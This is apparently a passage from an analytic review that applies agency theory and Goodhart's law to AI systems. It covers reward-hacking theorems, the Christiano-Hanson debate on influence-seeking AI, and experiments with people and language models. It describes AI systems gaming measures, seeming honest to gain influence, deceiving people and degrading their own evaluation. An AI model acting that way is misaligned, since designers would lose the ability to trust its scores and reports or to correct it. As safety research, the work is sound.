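Selling the business to the agent avoids the problem if he keeps the output itself. His income then depends on what customers will pay for the goods, so he gains nothing by fooling a meter. But he must have the money to buy the business, and the output must be something he can sell or use.

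The principal can also recover part of the guarantee if she knows how far the reading can exceed true output. If the gap is never more than $100, a half share still guarantees her $150. The agent's pay implies an average reading of at least $500, so true output averages at least $400, and she pays the agent half the reading. If the gap can reach $250, the guarantee falls to zero. If the agent can inflate the reading to at most twice the true output, the best share is about 35%, which guarantees her about $43.

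The designer therefore doesn't need a list of the agent's possible actions, but she needs a limit on how much they can affect the measure. If the agent knows the measure better than she does, he may be the only one who could tell her that limit, and he gains if she sets it too low.

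## Why a better optimiser can make a performance measure worse

A principal who pays an agent according to a measure has to know how far the agent can push that measure away from what she values. The British economist Charles Goodhart described a version of this problem in 1975, when governments hoped to steer the economy by targeting statistics such as the money supply. He observed that any statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it for control purposes. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the best-known wording, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

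Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied the evaluation of social programmes, made a harsher claim in the same decade than Goodhart, who warned that the link between a measure and its object weakens. Campbell argued that the more people use a number to make decisions about society, the more they will corrupt the number and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor.

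Both men were generalising from experience, and neither claim explains why a clever agent should do more damage than a dull one. A model of how the agent uses his effort helps explain this.

### One measure and several tasks

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard model in 1991. In the model, an agent has several tasks, and the principal can measure some of them better than others.

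Suppose a teacher is content to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how he divides them. At the school's request, he spends 20 hours on exam practice and 20 on experiments. Neither is much use without the other, so we model the pupils' benefit as the product of the hours spent on each, which is 400. The school then adds a bonus for exam practice, the only part it can measure. Even if the bonus is only one cent an hour, he moves all his time to exam practice, and the product falls to zero. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that the school may do best to pay no bonus at all, even if it measures exam practice perfectly.

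This depends on how the tasks interact. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) restates the distinction between substitutes, where effort on one task makes another harder, and complements, where it makes the other easier. If exam practice made the experiments easier to prepare, the bonus could get the school more of both.

Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan similarly find that giving each copy of an AI model a different reward and combining the copies' outputs can sometimes produce a mix that one copy would not produce under any single reward.

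### The angle between measure and value

In papers from 1992 and 2002, the economist George Baker asked how strongly a principal should reward a measure that responds to the wrong things. One arrow can represent how much each of the agent's actions raises the value to the principal, and a second arrow how much each action raises the measure. When the arrows point the same way, rewarding the measure produces the right mix of actions. The wider the angle between them, the more of his effort the agent wastes.

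For example, let an agent divide his attention between useful work *u* and gaming *g*. Useful work raises value and the measure one for one. Gaming raises only the measure, at rate *k*, so value is *u* and the measure is *u* + *kg*. Each kind of effort costs him half its square. If the principal pays *b* for each unit of the measure, he maximises

*b*(*u* + *kg*) − ½*u*² − ½*g*²,

so he chooses *u* = *b* and *g* = *bk*. Value less the cost of effort is then

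*b* − ½*b*²(1 + *k*²).

| Gaming skill *k* | Angle | Value less effort cost at *b* = 1 | Best *b* | Value less effort cost at the best *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 45° | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 72° | −4 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 84° | −49.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

At *k* = 3 and *b* = 1, the agent still does one unit of useful work, but also three units of gaming. The measure is 10, so he is paid 10, and his effort costs him 5. The principal loses 4 if the agent pays 5 up front for the job, and 9 if he has no money to pay.

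The best *b* is 1/(1 + *k*²), which falls towards zero as gaming skill grows. Even at that *b*, the two of them get only what a perfect measure would have given them multiplied by the squared cosine of the angle.

The principal also has to know *k* to choose *b*. If she believes that *k* is 1, she sets *b* at 0.5 and expects a gain of 0.25. If *k* is really 3, she loses 0.75. Any positive *b* produces a loss if *k* is large enough, specifically when *k*² exceeds 2/*b* − 1.

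An agent who gets equally better at everything does no harm here, provided the principal has chosen *b* well. If he doubles his skill at both useful work and gaming, the angle stays the same, and the best result at *k* = 3 rises from 0.05 to 0.20. If he doubles only his gaming skill, it falls to about 0.014. Likewise, in Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan's model, a larger budget of effort increases an agent's output without changing the mixes a designer can get from him. The danger is an agent whose skill at gaming improves faster than his skill at useful work. That seems plausible when the agent out-thinks the designer, because she chose the measure for its response to the useful work she knew about and could not check it against tricks she hadn't thought of. But the model doesn't show that this will happen, so the evidence has to come from people and trained agents.

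### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Baker's agent raises the measure on purpose, but a measure can also fail when nobody is trying to cheat. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four kinds of Goodhart effect, in which the link between a measure and what it is meant to track weakens. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both use their list.

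- A regressional effect occurs because the measure is only partly correlated with the goal. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will usually be less exceptional as players than they are as tall people.
- An extremal effect occurs when optimisation goes beyond the range in which the correlation held. A gardener who has seen crops improve with each extra handful of fertiliser may kill them with a sackful.
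- A causal effect occurs when raising the measure doesn't raise the goal. A thermometer reading goes up with the warmth of a room, but holding a match under the thermometer doesn't warm the room.
- An adversarial effect occurs when somebody with other aims exploits the measure, like the employee who clipped his pedometer to a dog.

A more capable agent makes some of the four effects more dangerous than others. The regressional effect mostly causes disappointment, and a principal who knows the correlation between the measure and the goal can allow for it. The extremal effect gets worse as search becomes more powerful, and *Embedded Agency* says the change can be sharp and come with little warning. Only the adversarial effect requires an agent who works against the principal's purpose.

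### When stricter selection stops helping

More optimisation can make the result worse without any intent, even in a simple search. Suppose the true quality of a proposal is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, and an assessor records it exactly except in one case in a thousand, when a fault adds anything up to a million to the score. If the principal picks the highest-scoring of ten proposals, its quality averages about 9. If she picks the highest-scoring of a million, she almost certainly gets the one with the largest error, and its quality averages about 5, the same as if she had picked at random.

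El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the general case, in which the measure is the goal plus an independent error. They find that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur.

| Error | What happens to the goal as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|
| Bell-shaped, with a bell-shaped goal | It keeps rising, while its correlation with the measure slowly fades |
| Exponential, with a bounded goal | It rises and then levels off |
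| Power law, with a bounded goal | It rises and then falls back to its average without any selection |

When a measure's errors follow a power law, errors many times the usual size are fairly common. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation of the measure is useless and strong when it is harmful.

Selecting only the highest-scoring options can be unsafe even when the measure correlates closely with the goal. Under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors, a designer with a correlation of 0.99 should select no fewer than the top 14%. To select only the top 1% safely, she would need a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors were bell-shaped, their corresponding rule would let her select roughly the top one in 50 billion with a correlation of 0.99. She can estimate the correlation from ordinary cases, but those cases may contain very few of the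 extreme errors she needs to know about.

They also simulate a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever he has already seen. The designer underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, her measure has a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. The version that does best on her measure scores 61,099 on it but only 986 on the true goal. The version that does best on the true goal scores 56,539 on that goal.

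Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. They call the effect benign if the correlation between the measure and the goal fades but the goal keeps improving. This happens when the goal and the error are both bell-shaped and the goal varies more than the error. Without that last condition, bell-shaped errors can be harmful too. If the goal has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4 and their covariance is −1.5, the goal falls on average by a quarter of a point for each point the measure rises. In another example, large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal, and selecting on the measure drives the goal towards its minimum. A gaming agent could easily produce this pattern by diverting effort from the work to inflating the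 measure.

### When the measure leaves something out

A measure can also have no errors and still omit things the principal cares about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) builds on Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's comparison of reward functions to incomplete contracts. It studies a robot whose designer values many attributes of the world but rewards the robot for only some of them.

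Their example is a website that recommends content. The designer wants advertising revenue, good engagement, diverse content and a healthy community, and the total value is the sum of the four. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. Suppose that none can fall below zero, and that the site starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and community, a total of 16. The designer rewards only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. As the system shifts attention evenly from the other two to these, the total rises to 20, where all four are equal. It continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the others are zero, by which point the total has fallen to 14.1, so the designer would have been better off with a weaker optimiser that stopped halfway.

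Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any fixed, incomplete measure eventually leaves the designer arbitrarily badly off under two conditions. The attributes the measure omits must be able to fall far enough, and moving the world a long way in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse for her. Diminishing returns are typically enough to meet the second condition. The result holds whatever method the robot uses to optimise.

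They consider two remedies. The robot could hold constant every attribute that the designer didn't mention, so that any gain in the measure would also be a gain for her. But it would have to know what those attributes are, and she gave it an incomplete measure because she couldn't list them all. Alternatively, she could keep revising the measure, each time rewarding the attributes that matter most to her relative to the resources they use. This works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with her revisions. If it may be wasteful, the only instruction that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Revision can also fail if the robot works faster than she expects, even if it follows every rule.

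A reward can do similar damage if it is correct everywhere except for a small bonus on something useful. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for rewards that treat a step towards the goal as slightly valuable in itself. For example, a courier who earns $1,000 per delivery and needs 100 days to make one averages $10 a day. His employer knows that couriers need fuel, and adds $50 for every day he spends with a full tank. He then parks at the filling station and makes $50 a day, though he might have kept driving if he hadn't compared the two payoffs.

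### Measures that cannot mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* whether a designer can find a measure that is safe however hard the agent pursues it. They call a measure hackable if it ranks one policy, or way of behaving, above another whose true value is higher.

They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If she rewards only the attic, the measure is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. If she rewards the attic and the bedroom equally, the measure leaves out the kitchen but is unhackable, because the robot can never earn more by switching to a set of rooms that is worth less to her.

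However, this safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic earns a reward of 1 and is worth 1. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the bedroom nine times out of ten earns 0.9 and is worth 1.9, so the worse policy gets the higher reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. Suppose the agent can choose any policy, including random ones, and the true value is not the same for all policies. Then any measure that distinguishes between policies can be hacked unless it ranks them exactly as the true value does. The same holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum.

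For a finite list of policies, they show that a measure can be unhackable without agreeing completely with the true value. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result slightly by showing that it fails when all the policies lie on a single line, as two policies and a coin toss between them do. The same paper considers a designer who has the right reward but tests the agent in an imperfect simulation. If the set of policies is rich enough, then apart from trivial cases, a simulation that doesn't rank every pair of policies as reality does will again rank some pair in the opposite order. In this setting, even a finite list doesn't guarantee that the designer can find a safe simulation that differs from reality.

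These theorems are less alarming than they sound, because any disagreement counts, however small, even one where an excellent policy gets a low score. An agent seeking a high score is unlikely to find such a policy. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable measure is far from certain to be hacked. But the designer can't establish safety from the measure alone, because she also needs to know which policies the agent will find. That is difficult if he can think of policies she can't.

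### Wang and Huang's argument about tools

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmström and Milgrom's model to AI systems. They claim that reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing the task the score was meant to measure, is inevitable and gets worse without limit as systems gain more tools. They start from five axioms:

- The quality of the agent's work has several dimensions.
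- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
- The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has limited resources.
- When he has several tools, at least a fixed fraction of all the possible pairs add a new dimension of quality.

Wang and Huang intend these to be undeniable, and the first four are hard to dispute. But the main theorem also needs an assumption about what the agent wants. If a quality is worth *w* to the designer and the evaluation rewards it at rate *r*, the agent gives it a weight of λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*. If the evaluation doesn't cover it, he gives it only (1 − λ)*w*. Here λ measures how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's goals, drives him. The distortion index is the agent's weight divided by the designer's.

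The table shows an example in which λ is ½, the designer values three qualities equally, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort the agent puts into it.

| Quality | Worth to designer | Reward | Distortion index | Share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant tone | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 73% |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 18% |
| Admitting doubt | 1 | none | 0.5 | 8% |

The designer wanted a third of the effort to go to each quality, and she loses 9% of the possible value. According to the theorem, the agent underinvests in whatever the evaluation doesn't cover. This follows almost directly from the assumption, already built into the weights, that he cares less about those qualities.

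Wang and Huang argue that designers can calculate the index before releasing a system by tracing how a reward model responds to each quality. But designers would also need λ, which means observing how the agent behaves when nobody is evaluating him. The index can also mislead, because the agent may not overinvest in a quality whose reward exceeds its worth, although Wang and Huang state that he always does. If tone earned 5 and accuracy earned 2, accuracy would have an index of 1.5 but get only 20% of the effort, because tone would use up so much of the budget.

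Their argument about tools rests on counting. If each tool has one quality and each pair of tools adds another, 10 tools have 55 qualities and 100 tools have 5,050. The table assumes that the designer can make five checks per tool, that all qualities are worth the same, and that each check pays twice what the quality is worth. The last two columns show how much of the possible value she loses with two kinds of agent.

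| Tools | Qualities | Share checked | Loss if λ is ½ | Loss if he cares only about the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 91% | 2% | 5% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 10% | 11% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 1% | 2% | 90% |

Coverage shrinks, as Wang and Huang say, but the loss need not keep growing. When λ is ½, the loss falls again at 1,000 tools because so few rewards are left to pull the agent away from what the designer wants. With no rewards at all, the agent would divide his effort exactly as the designer would. Wang and Huang's proof assumes that distortion increases as coverage falls, which their main theorem doesn't show. Their conclusion is much more plausible for an agent who cares almost entirely about the score, but whether AI systems are like that is an empirical question.

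The growth axiom is also stronger than it looks. Wang and Huang defend it by arguing that combining tools would be pointless if they never interacted. Their argument rules out having no interactions at all, but it allows the fraction of pairs that interact to shrink as the number of tools grows. If each tool interacted with only ten others, 1,000 tools would have about 6,000 qualities, and 5,000 checks would cover most of them.

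They also argue that a single overall score can't replace many separate checks, because one number gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. But how well a score tracks value matters more than how many numbers it contains. Carroll's contract pays the agent a share of output, which is also a single number, and it works because output is what the principal values.

So far the agent has taken the evaluation as given. Wang and Huang conjecture that, above some threshold of capability, he will also use resources to make his work harder to evaluate. They call this the Campbell regime, and suggest that a more capable agent could then leave the designer worse off. Their partial analysis indicates that degrading the evaluation starts to benefit the agent at some level of capability. Whether it continues to benefit him above that level depends on how quickly his effort reduces what the evaluator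 can see, and they haven't shown that it does in general.

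## The dispute over applying agency theory to agents smarter than their principals

Wang and Huang's conjecture that a capable enough agent could leave the designer worse off relates to an older argument between the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano warned that AI systems would do well on the measures people use while people gradually lost control of the results. Hanson replied that a large literature on agents contained nothing so extreme.

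### Christiano's warning and Hanson's reply

Christiano distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. A police force can reduce reported crime by trying many methods and keeping whichever works, but some of those methods will only discourage people from reporting crimes. Machine learning makes this worse because it can search through far more methods. At first, people can notice and fix a faulty measure, but as the system becomes more complex, they need automated help, which they also have to judge by measures.

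He also fears that training will produce some systems that seek influence. Such a system would score well in training because that is a good way to gain influence. If designers then give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best way to gain it. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would by default. He argues that anyone who wants to suppress these systems has to understand more than the systems do, and a principal whose agent out-thinks her no longer does.

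Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, reads this as a claim about agency. He distinguishes agency rents, which the agent gains, from agency failure, where the principal gets less of what she wants whether or not the agent gains. He expects both to grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work, so an agent whose work is worth twice as much also causes about twice the loss.

According to Hanson, economists have found that agency problems are worse when actions are hidden, results are noisy, or agents are hard to replace or can easily coordinate, but have not found that they are worse when agents are smarter. He says economists' models usually assume an agent who reasons perfectly, and the losses are still modest. He doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would do better with stupid ministers. He concludes that anyone who thinks AI is radically different bears the burden of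 argument.

Myerson's example of a penniless manager shows what Hanson's proportional growth requires. Suppose the abuse is worth only $5 to the manager, so the investors can keep him diligent by paying him $20 for success. The table shows what happens if he becomes more capable in different ways.

| Change | Manager's expected gain | Investors' expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 | $10 |
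| All the sums of money double | $20 | $20 |
| Only the value of the abuse doubles, and the investors know | $20 | $0 |
| Only the value of the abuse doubles, and the investors don't know | $15 | −$45 |

Losses grow in proportion to the project only if the manager's opportunities for abuse grow no faster than the project does. If those opportunities grow faster and the investors know it, they can refuse to hire him, so they never do worse than zero. They lose money only if they misjudge what he can do. As a commenter on Hanson's post observed, a standard model leaves this case out because it assumes a principal rational enough to refuse any deal that would hurt her.

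In the last row, the manager gains only $5 more than at the start, while the investors do $55 worse. Almost all of the damage is agency failure, so losses can be large even when rents are modest.

In a related reply in the comments, Christiano pointed out that the standard models assume the principal is infinitely smart too, and he thought most researchers would treat greater intelligence as better information. Hanson answered that only certain kinds of information cause trouble, such as information about the agent's ability and effort, and he saw no reason to expect smarter agents to have much more of it. Both replies fit the case where the investors know they might be missing something, but investors who have never thought of the larger abuse don't know what information they lack.

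Hanson also said that economists had modelled perfectly rational agents working for less rational principals and had found no huge extra rents. A reader asked for examples and got a search link and three works, but reported that these dealt with agents less rational than their principals or with parties who were equally limited. Unless better examples turn up, this part of Hanson's case has little support.

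Christiano added a neighbouring king to the story of the young monarch. If that king hires much cleverer advisers, the child has to rely more on his own advisers to keep up, and gradually loses influence to them. Refusing to delegate protects a principal only if she can do without an agent, and competition can make that impossible.

### Deposed kings

Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, took the example of the monarch literally, citing two real boy kings. Richard III, the protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. The ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, lost his throne to his chief administrator after 36 days. Armstrong argues that economists find modest losses because they study settings where strong institutions punish the worst betrayals, and that powerful AI agents might not face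 such institutions.

As one commenter pointed out, a list of deposed children is weak evidence about intelligence. Testing whether the gap in ability matters would require comparing how often advisers depose child rulers and adult rulers. Richard also escaped his contract altogether, which cannot happen if enforcement works. But the investors in the table lose $45 even though every payment is enforced, so a principal can lose heavily without the kind of failure Armstrong describes.

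### The search of 2020

For *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson searched the economic literature and consulted several economists. They found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. The economist Takuro Yamashita told them that theorists could build such models but had mostly not needed them for the questions they were asking. Economists more often study cases where the principal is the cleverer party, such as a firm that exploits its customers' mistakes.

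Carlier and Davidson don't describe how they searched, so it is hard to judge what they missed. They seem to have looked mainly at contract theory. Nisan and Ronen's work on designers who cannot compute the best outcome is arguably relevant, but it belongs to computer science.

They also found the models brittle, meaning a small change in assumptions can completely change the best contract. They quote the textbook *Contract Theory*, which states that the basic model of hidden action yields very few general results about the form of the best contract. Hanson replied in the comments that people can make this complaint about any theory. Robust contracting has since reduced the problem but not removed it. Carroll's fixed share works for a wide range of unknown actions, but it is no longer the best contract if the agent can try several projects in turn.

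The search also cleared up a misunderstanding when Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that he didn't expect AI systems to earn unusually high rents. He expected them to earn ordinary rents, grow rich from these and end up with more influence over the future than people have. People might be richer than before, unless the two sides came into conflict. People's loss of influence would come after the job is finished, so a model of the job can't measure it. Similarly, if an employee buys a gun with his wages and shoots his employer, the harm isn't an agency rent.

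Hanson had already heard a version of this answer. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said the answer had baffled him because he had taken agency failure to be the whole point of Christiano's post. That reading was understandable because Christiano had written about measures diverging from what people want, which is an agency problem by any ordinary definition.

### Where rents come from

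AI systems can grow rich on rents only if something stops competition from eliminating those rents. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, raised this issue in the comments on Carlier and Davidson's post. He expected agents to underbid one another until no rent was left, and pointed to a standard model with hidden effort in which the agent earns none. Carlier and Davidson then changed their claim that AI agents *will* get rents to the claim that they *could*, explaining that competition is never perfect in practice. Dai still asked why imperfect monitoring should produce rents at all.

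The example of the penniless manager suggests an answer. The investors have to pay him $20 for success, although he would take the job for less. If a rival offers to do it for $12, they should turn the rival down, because at that price he would expect $6 from diligence and $8 from abuse. Competition can't push the payment below $20 while every candidate is penniless and equally tempted. If each candidate had $10 to forfeit on failure, the rent would disappear.

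This weakens one of Carlier and Davidson's reasons for expecting low rents from AI agents. They note that an AI system is easy to copy, so many agents could compete for each job. But identical copies would be equally tempted to cheat, so the principal would gain nothing by choosing among them. Giving the system something to lose would help more. Hadfield and Koh discuss giving AI agents legal personhood, with assets in their own names that a court could seize. Such assets could work like the manager's $10 stake, provided the system cares about keeping them.

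### Whether models of unawareness can teach anything

Carlier and Davidson were most pessimistic about AI accidents, in which the designer overlooks a catastrophic action. They asked the economist Daniel Garrett about an AI system for controlling the climate, an example loosely based on one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Garrett replied that it would be easy to model. A principal rewards an agent for reducing carbon dioxide, thinking the only way is to capture and store it. The agent knows of a chemical reaction that would also reduce it but indirectly kill everyone, so the principal has unknowingly paid him to kill everyone. Garrett suggested that economists rarely study such cases because the conclusion is so immediate. He added that no one should take the literature to show that they can't happen.

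Carlier and Davidson gave two other reasons for doubting that such models would help. Nobody knows what actions a superintelligent system might find, so the modeler would have to guess at them. And the main uncertainty is whether the designer will overlook something, but the modeler has to assume an answer to that when building the model. The AI scientist Yann LeCun, for instance, thinks that simple terms in the objective would easily prevent harmful actions. He couldn't use an agency model to check whether his terms covered all of them.

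Hanson replied in the comments that ordinary working relationships are full of unawareness. He argued that if it mattered as much as Carlier and Davidson thought, economists would gain a lot by modelling it, and that those who think it matters bear a mild burden to produce the models. He added that supply and demand is a useful model even though its conclusions follow directly from its assumptions. The respondent answered that AI might involve unawareness on a completely different scale, and conceded that such a break with past experience counts against the accident scenario, but thought it would follow fairly naturally from a sudden, massive gap in intelligence.

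Later theory supports Hanson on the value of these models. It wasn't obvious that an agent would do best to reveal extreme options and hide the ones near the principal's preferred limit, or that a supplier would mention unforeseen costs but keep quiet about unforeseen savings. Pram and Schipper found payments that get participants to reveal everything they know. But these results assume that people understand an action as soon as someone describes it, and a particular designer can't use them to find out whether she has overlooked a catastrophe.

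Carroll showed in 2015 how to guarantee the principal a profit without listing the agent's unknown actions, so the objection that a modeller has to guess those actions was already too strong in 2020. The guarantee requires that the contract reward the output the principal values and that the agent's possible losses be limited. Where both conditions hold, a much smarter agent need not be a disaster, as Hanson expected. The guarantee does not cover the AI systems Christiano describes, because they pursue measures that no longer match what people want.

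### Do AI systems behave like economic agents?

All of these models assume an agent with fairly stable aims who pursues them competently. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggested that economists' work on incomplete contracts could help with AI alignment, but that doesn't settle whether AI systems behave like the agents in these models. Hadfield and Koh report experiments in which language models chose as if they were maximising expected utility, which is roughly how economists expect people to choose. The language models' training material includes economics textbooks, which may explain the result.

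They also report evidence on the other side. Other researchers have questioned whether language models have stable preferences. In a 2024 test of economic reasoning, the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 33% better than guessing. Developers have since replaced that model with far more capable ones, so the score is weak evidence about current systems. It may matter more that when researchers trained a language model to write insecure code, it also began advising users to hire an assassin to deal with marital trouble. Economists would normally expect a change in incentives for one task to affect closely related tasks, but marital advice has little to do with writing code.

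Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents needn't dislike work the way most people do. A developer could in principle design an agent that never shirks, which would remove the usual reason for performance pay. The developer would still have to specify what the agent should work towards. If that aim is badly chosen, a bonus based on the same faulty measure would make the problem worse.

Economists have also modeled an outcome as extreme as Christiano's, but in markets, with no contract between a principal and an agent. Hadfield and Koh describe a 2023 model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can make either consumer goods or more machines. Some machines have a mutation that makes them multiply faster, and buyers can't reliably tell them from the others. In every stable equilibrium, the mutants spread until machines only make machines and human consumption falls to zero. This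 is relevant to Christiano's worry about influence-seeking systems, but the result depends on machines that reproduce and that buyers can't reliably tell apart.

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that agency theory fits AI systems well. They consider an AI system that divides a task among other AI systems and supervises them. Each subordinate reads material that the supervisor hasn't seen, its reasoning may be hidden, and its aims are hard to work out from its internal numbers. Citing tests in which language models deceived people or pursued goals of their own, they conclude that hidden information and conflicting goals, the two ingredients of an agency problem, are both present. They recommend closer monitoring where actions are hidden, and more thorough tests where a system may be hiding its goals.

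Their main worked example is a bonus for a gold miner whose employer can't see how hard he works. Like the investors in Myerson's example, the employer can set the right bonus only because she knows everything the miner can do.

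## Experiments with people, language models and trained agents

Controlled experiments can test some of these theories directly, because the experimenter sets the payoffs and watches what the participants do. The people in these experiments often departed from theory because they distrusted or resented each other, so their behavior is fairly weak evidence of how a cleverer agent would act. Language models and trained agents provide more relevant evidence. They often exploited an opportunity when doing so raised their payoff, and greater capability sometimes made this worse.

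### Buyers who lied when honesty paid better

Under Maskin and Tirole's contract, one party announces what a deal is worth and the other can challenge a lie. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, tested a simpler mechanism from the same family on 348 students at the University of Melbourne.

In each round, a buyer and a seller trade a container that is worth either 70 or 20 points to the buyer, with equal probability. Both know its value, but the contract can't refer to it directly. The buyer announces 70 or 20 and pays half that amount, unless the seller challenges him. If the seller does, the buyer pays a fine of 25 and can then buy the container for 75 if he announced 70, or for 25 if he announced 20. If he buys, the seller gets the fine as well as the price. If he refuses, there is no trade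 and the seller also loses 25.

The table shows what the buyer earns from a container worth 70, if he makes the best of any challenge.

| Buyer's announcement | Seller lets it stand | Seller challenges |
|---|---|---|
| 70 (true) | 35 | −25 |
| 20 (false) | 60 | 20 |

The seller earns 50 instead of 10 if she challenges the lie, but loses 25 instead of earning 35 if she challenges the truth. A buyer who trusts her to see this expects 35 from honesty and 20 from lying.

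The sellers behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts. They challenged 93.4% of the lies and only 4.1% of the true announcements of 70. The buyers still lied in 30.8% of the cases where the container was worth 70. About 38% of the buyers never lied, and about 11% lied every time.

To find out why, Aghion and colleagues ran longer sessions with another 90 people and paid the buyers for accurate guesses about the sellers. On average, buyers thought a true announcement of 70 had a 30.4% chance of being challenged, but the actual rate was 9.1%. They thought a lie had a 58.7% chance of being challenged, but the actual rate was 85.0%. Based on those average guesses, a buyer would expect about 17 points from honesty and 37 from lying. Based on the actual rates, he would expect about 30 from honesty and 26 from lying.

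In 73% of the cases where a buyer told the truth, his own guesses implied that lying would earn him more. So the mechanism's incentives don't explain much of the honesty, and Aghion and colleagues attribute it to a preference for telling the truth.

Experience didn't solve the problem. The rate of lying was still close to 40% in the last five rounds of these longer sessions, and a buyer who always lies never finds out how sellers treat an honest one.

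Aghion and colleagues tested whether fear was the cause by forbidding sellers to challenge an announcement of 70. Lying fell by about 16 percentage points overall, and to 7.1% among buyers who played under this rule in the second half of a session. However, the shorter mechanism doesn't work when both parties have something to announce.

### Small doubts about the value

The same experiment tested Aghion and his co-authors' 2012 objection that slight doubts about the value can make this kind of mechanism fail. Each participant saw a ball drawn from the container but did not learn the value for certain. A red ball suggested a value of 70 and a blue one 20.

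| Accuracy of each signal | Buyers who saw a high signal and announced 20 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 30.8% |
| 95% | 45.9% |
| 90% | 52.2% |

Buyers lied roughly as often when signals were right 99% of the time as when they were right 95% of the time. Sellers still challenged more than 85% of the lies, so buyers would have done better to tell the truth.

For players who care only about money, the theory had predicted a slightly different problem. In the equilibrium that Aghion and colleagues consider most relevant, buyers are honest but sellers sometimes challenge them anyway. Sellers challenged honest buyers about a fifth of the time in the 95% and 90% treatments. The theory can also explain the buyers' lies, but only if it assumes that some people will pay to hurt someone who has challenged them.

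It is unclear whether a more capable agent would lie more or less than these buyers did. The buyers lied because they misjudged the sellers. A buyer who knew the sellers' real challenge rates in the main sessions would have expected 33 points from honesty and 23 from lying, so better forecasting would have made him more honest. But this depends on sellers being able to recognise a lie. If false challenges stayed at 4.1%, lying would earn more than honesty once sellers missed more than about 31% of lies. A seller who doesn't understand what she is selling could easily miss that many, and a buyer who forecasts well would know it.

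### Retaliation against fair challenges

A buyer caught lying can also refuse the second offer out of spite. In the Melbourne experiment, refusing would have cost him 45 points and the seller 75, so he would have paid 60 cents for each dollar the seller lost. Aghion and colleagues chose these numbers because data from a related experiment suggested that people would pay only 17 to 46 cents to destroy a dollar of the seller's money.

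Ernst Fehr, Michael Powell and Tom Wilkening found in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (2021) that large fines led people to retaliate against legitimate challenges. Retaliation can make the mechanism fail, because a seller who expects it has less reason to challenge, and a buyer who expects no challenge has less reason to be honest. In an earlier version of the work, *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (2014), most participants opted out of the mechanism when they had the choice.

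The 2021 article is more encouraging. Fehr and colleagues added the desire to reciprocate to the theory and used it to design a different mechanism, which achieved high rates of honesty and efficiency. But the designer also has to know roughly how much the participants will pay to punish each other. She can measure this in students in a laboratory, though it would be harder to measure in an AI system that can tell what she is measuring and why.

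Maskin suggested to Aghion and colleagues, who agreed that the idea deserved a test, that people who write their own contract might talk through how it would work and so come to trust each other's reasoning. This might help with the buyers' fear, but it doesn't help a party who can't tell whether the other's announcement is true.

### Language models that write contracts

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had language models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol) negotiate contracts and then carry them out. The researchers told each model to earn as much as it could.

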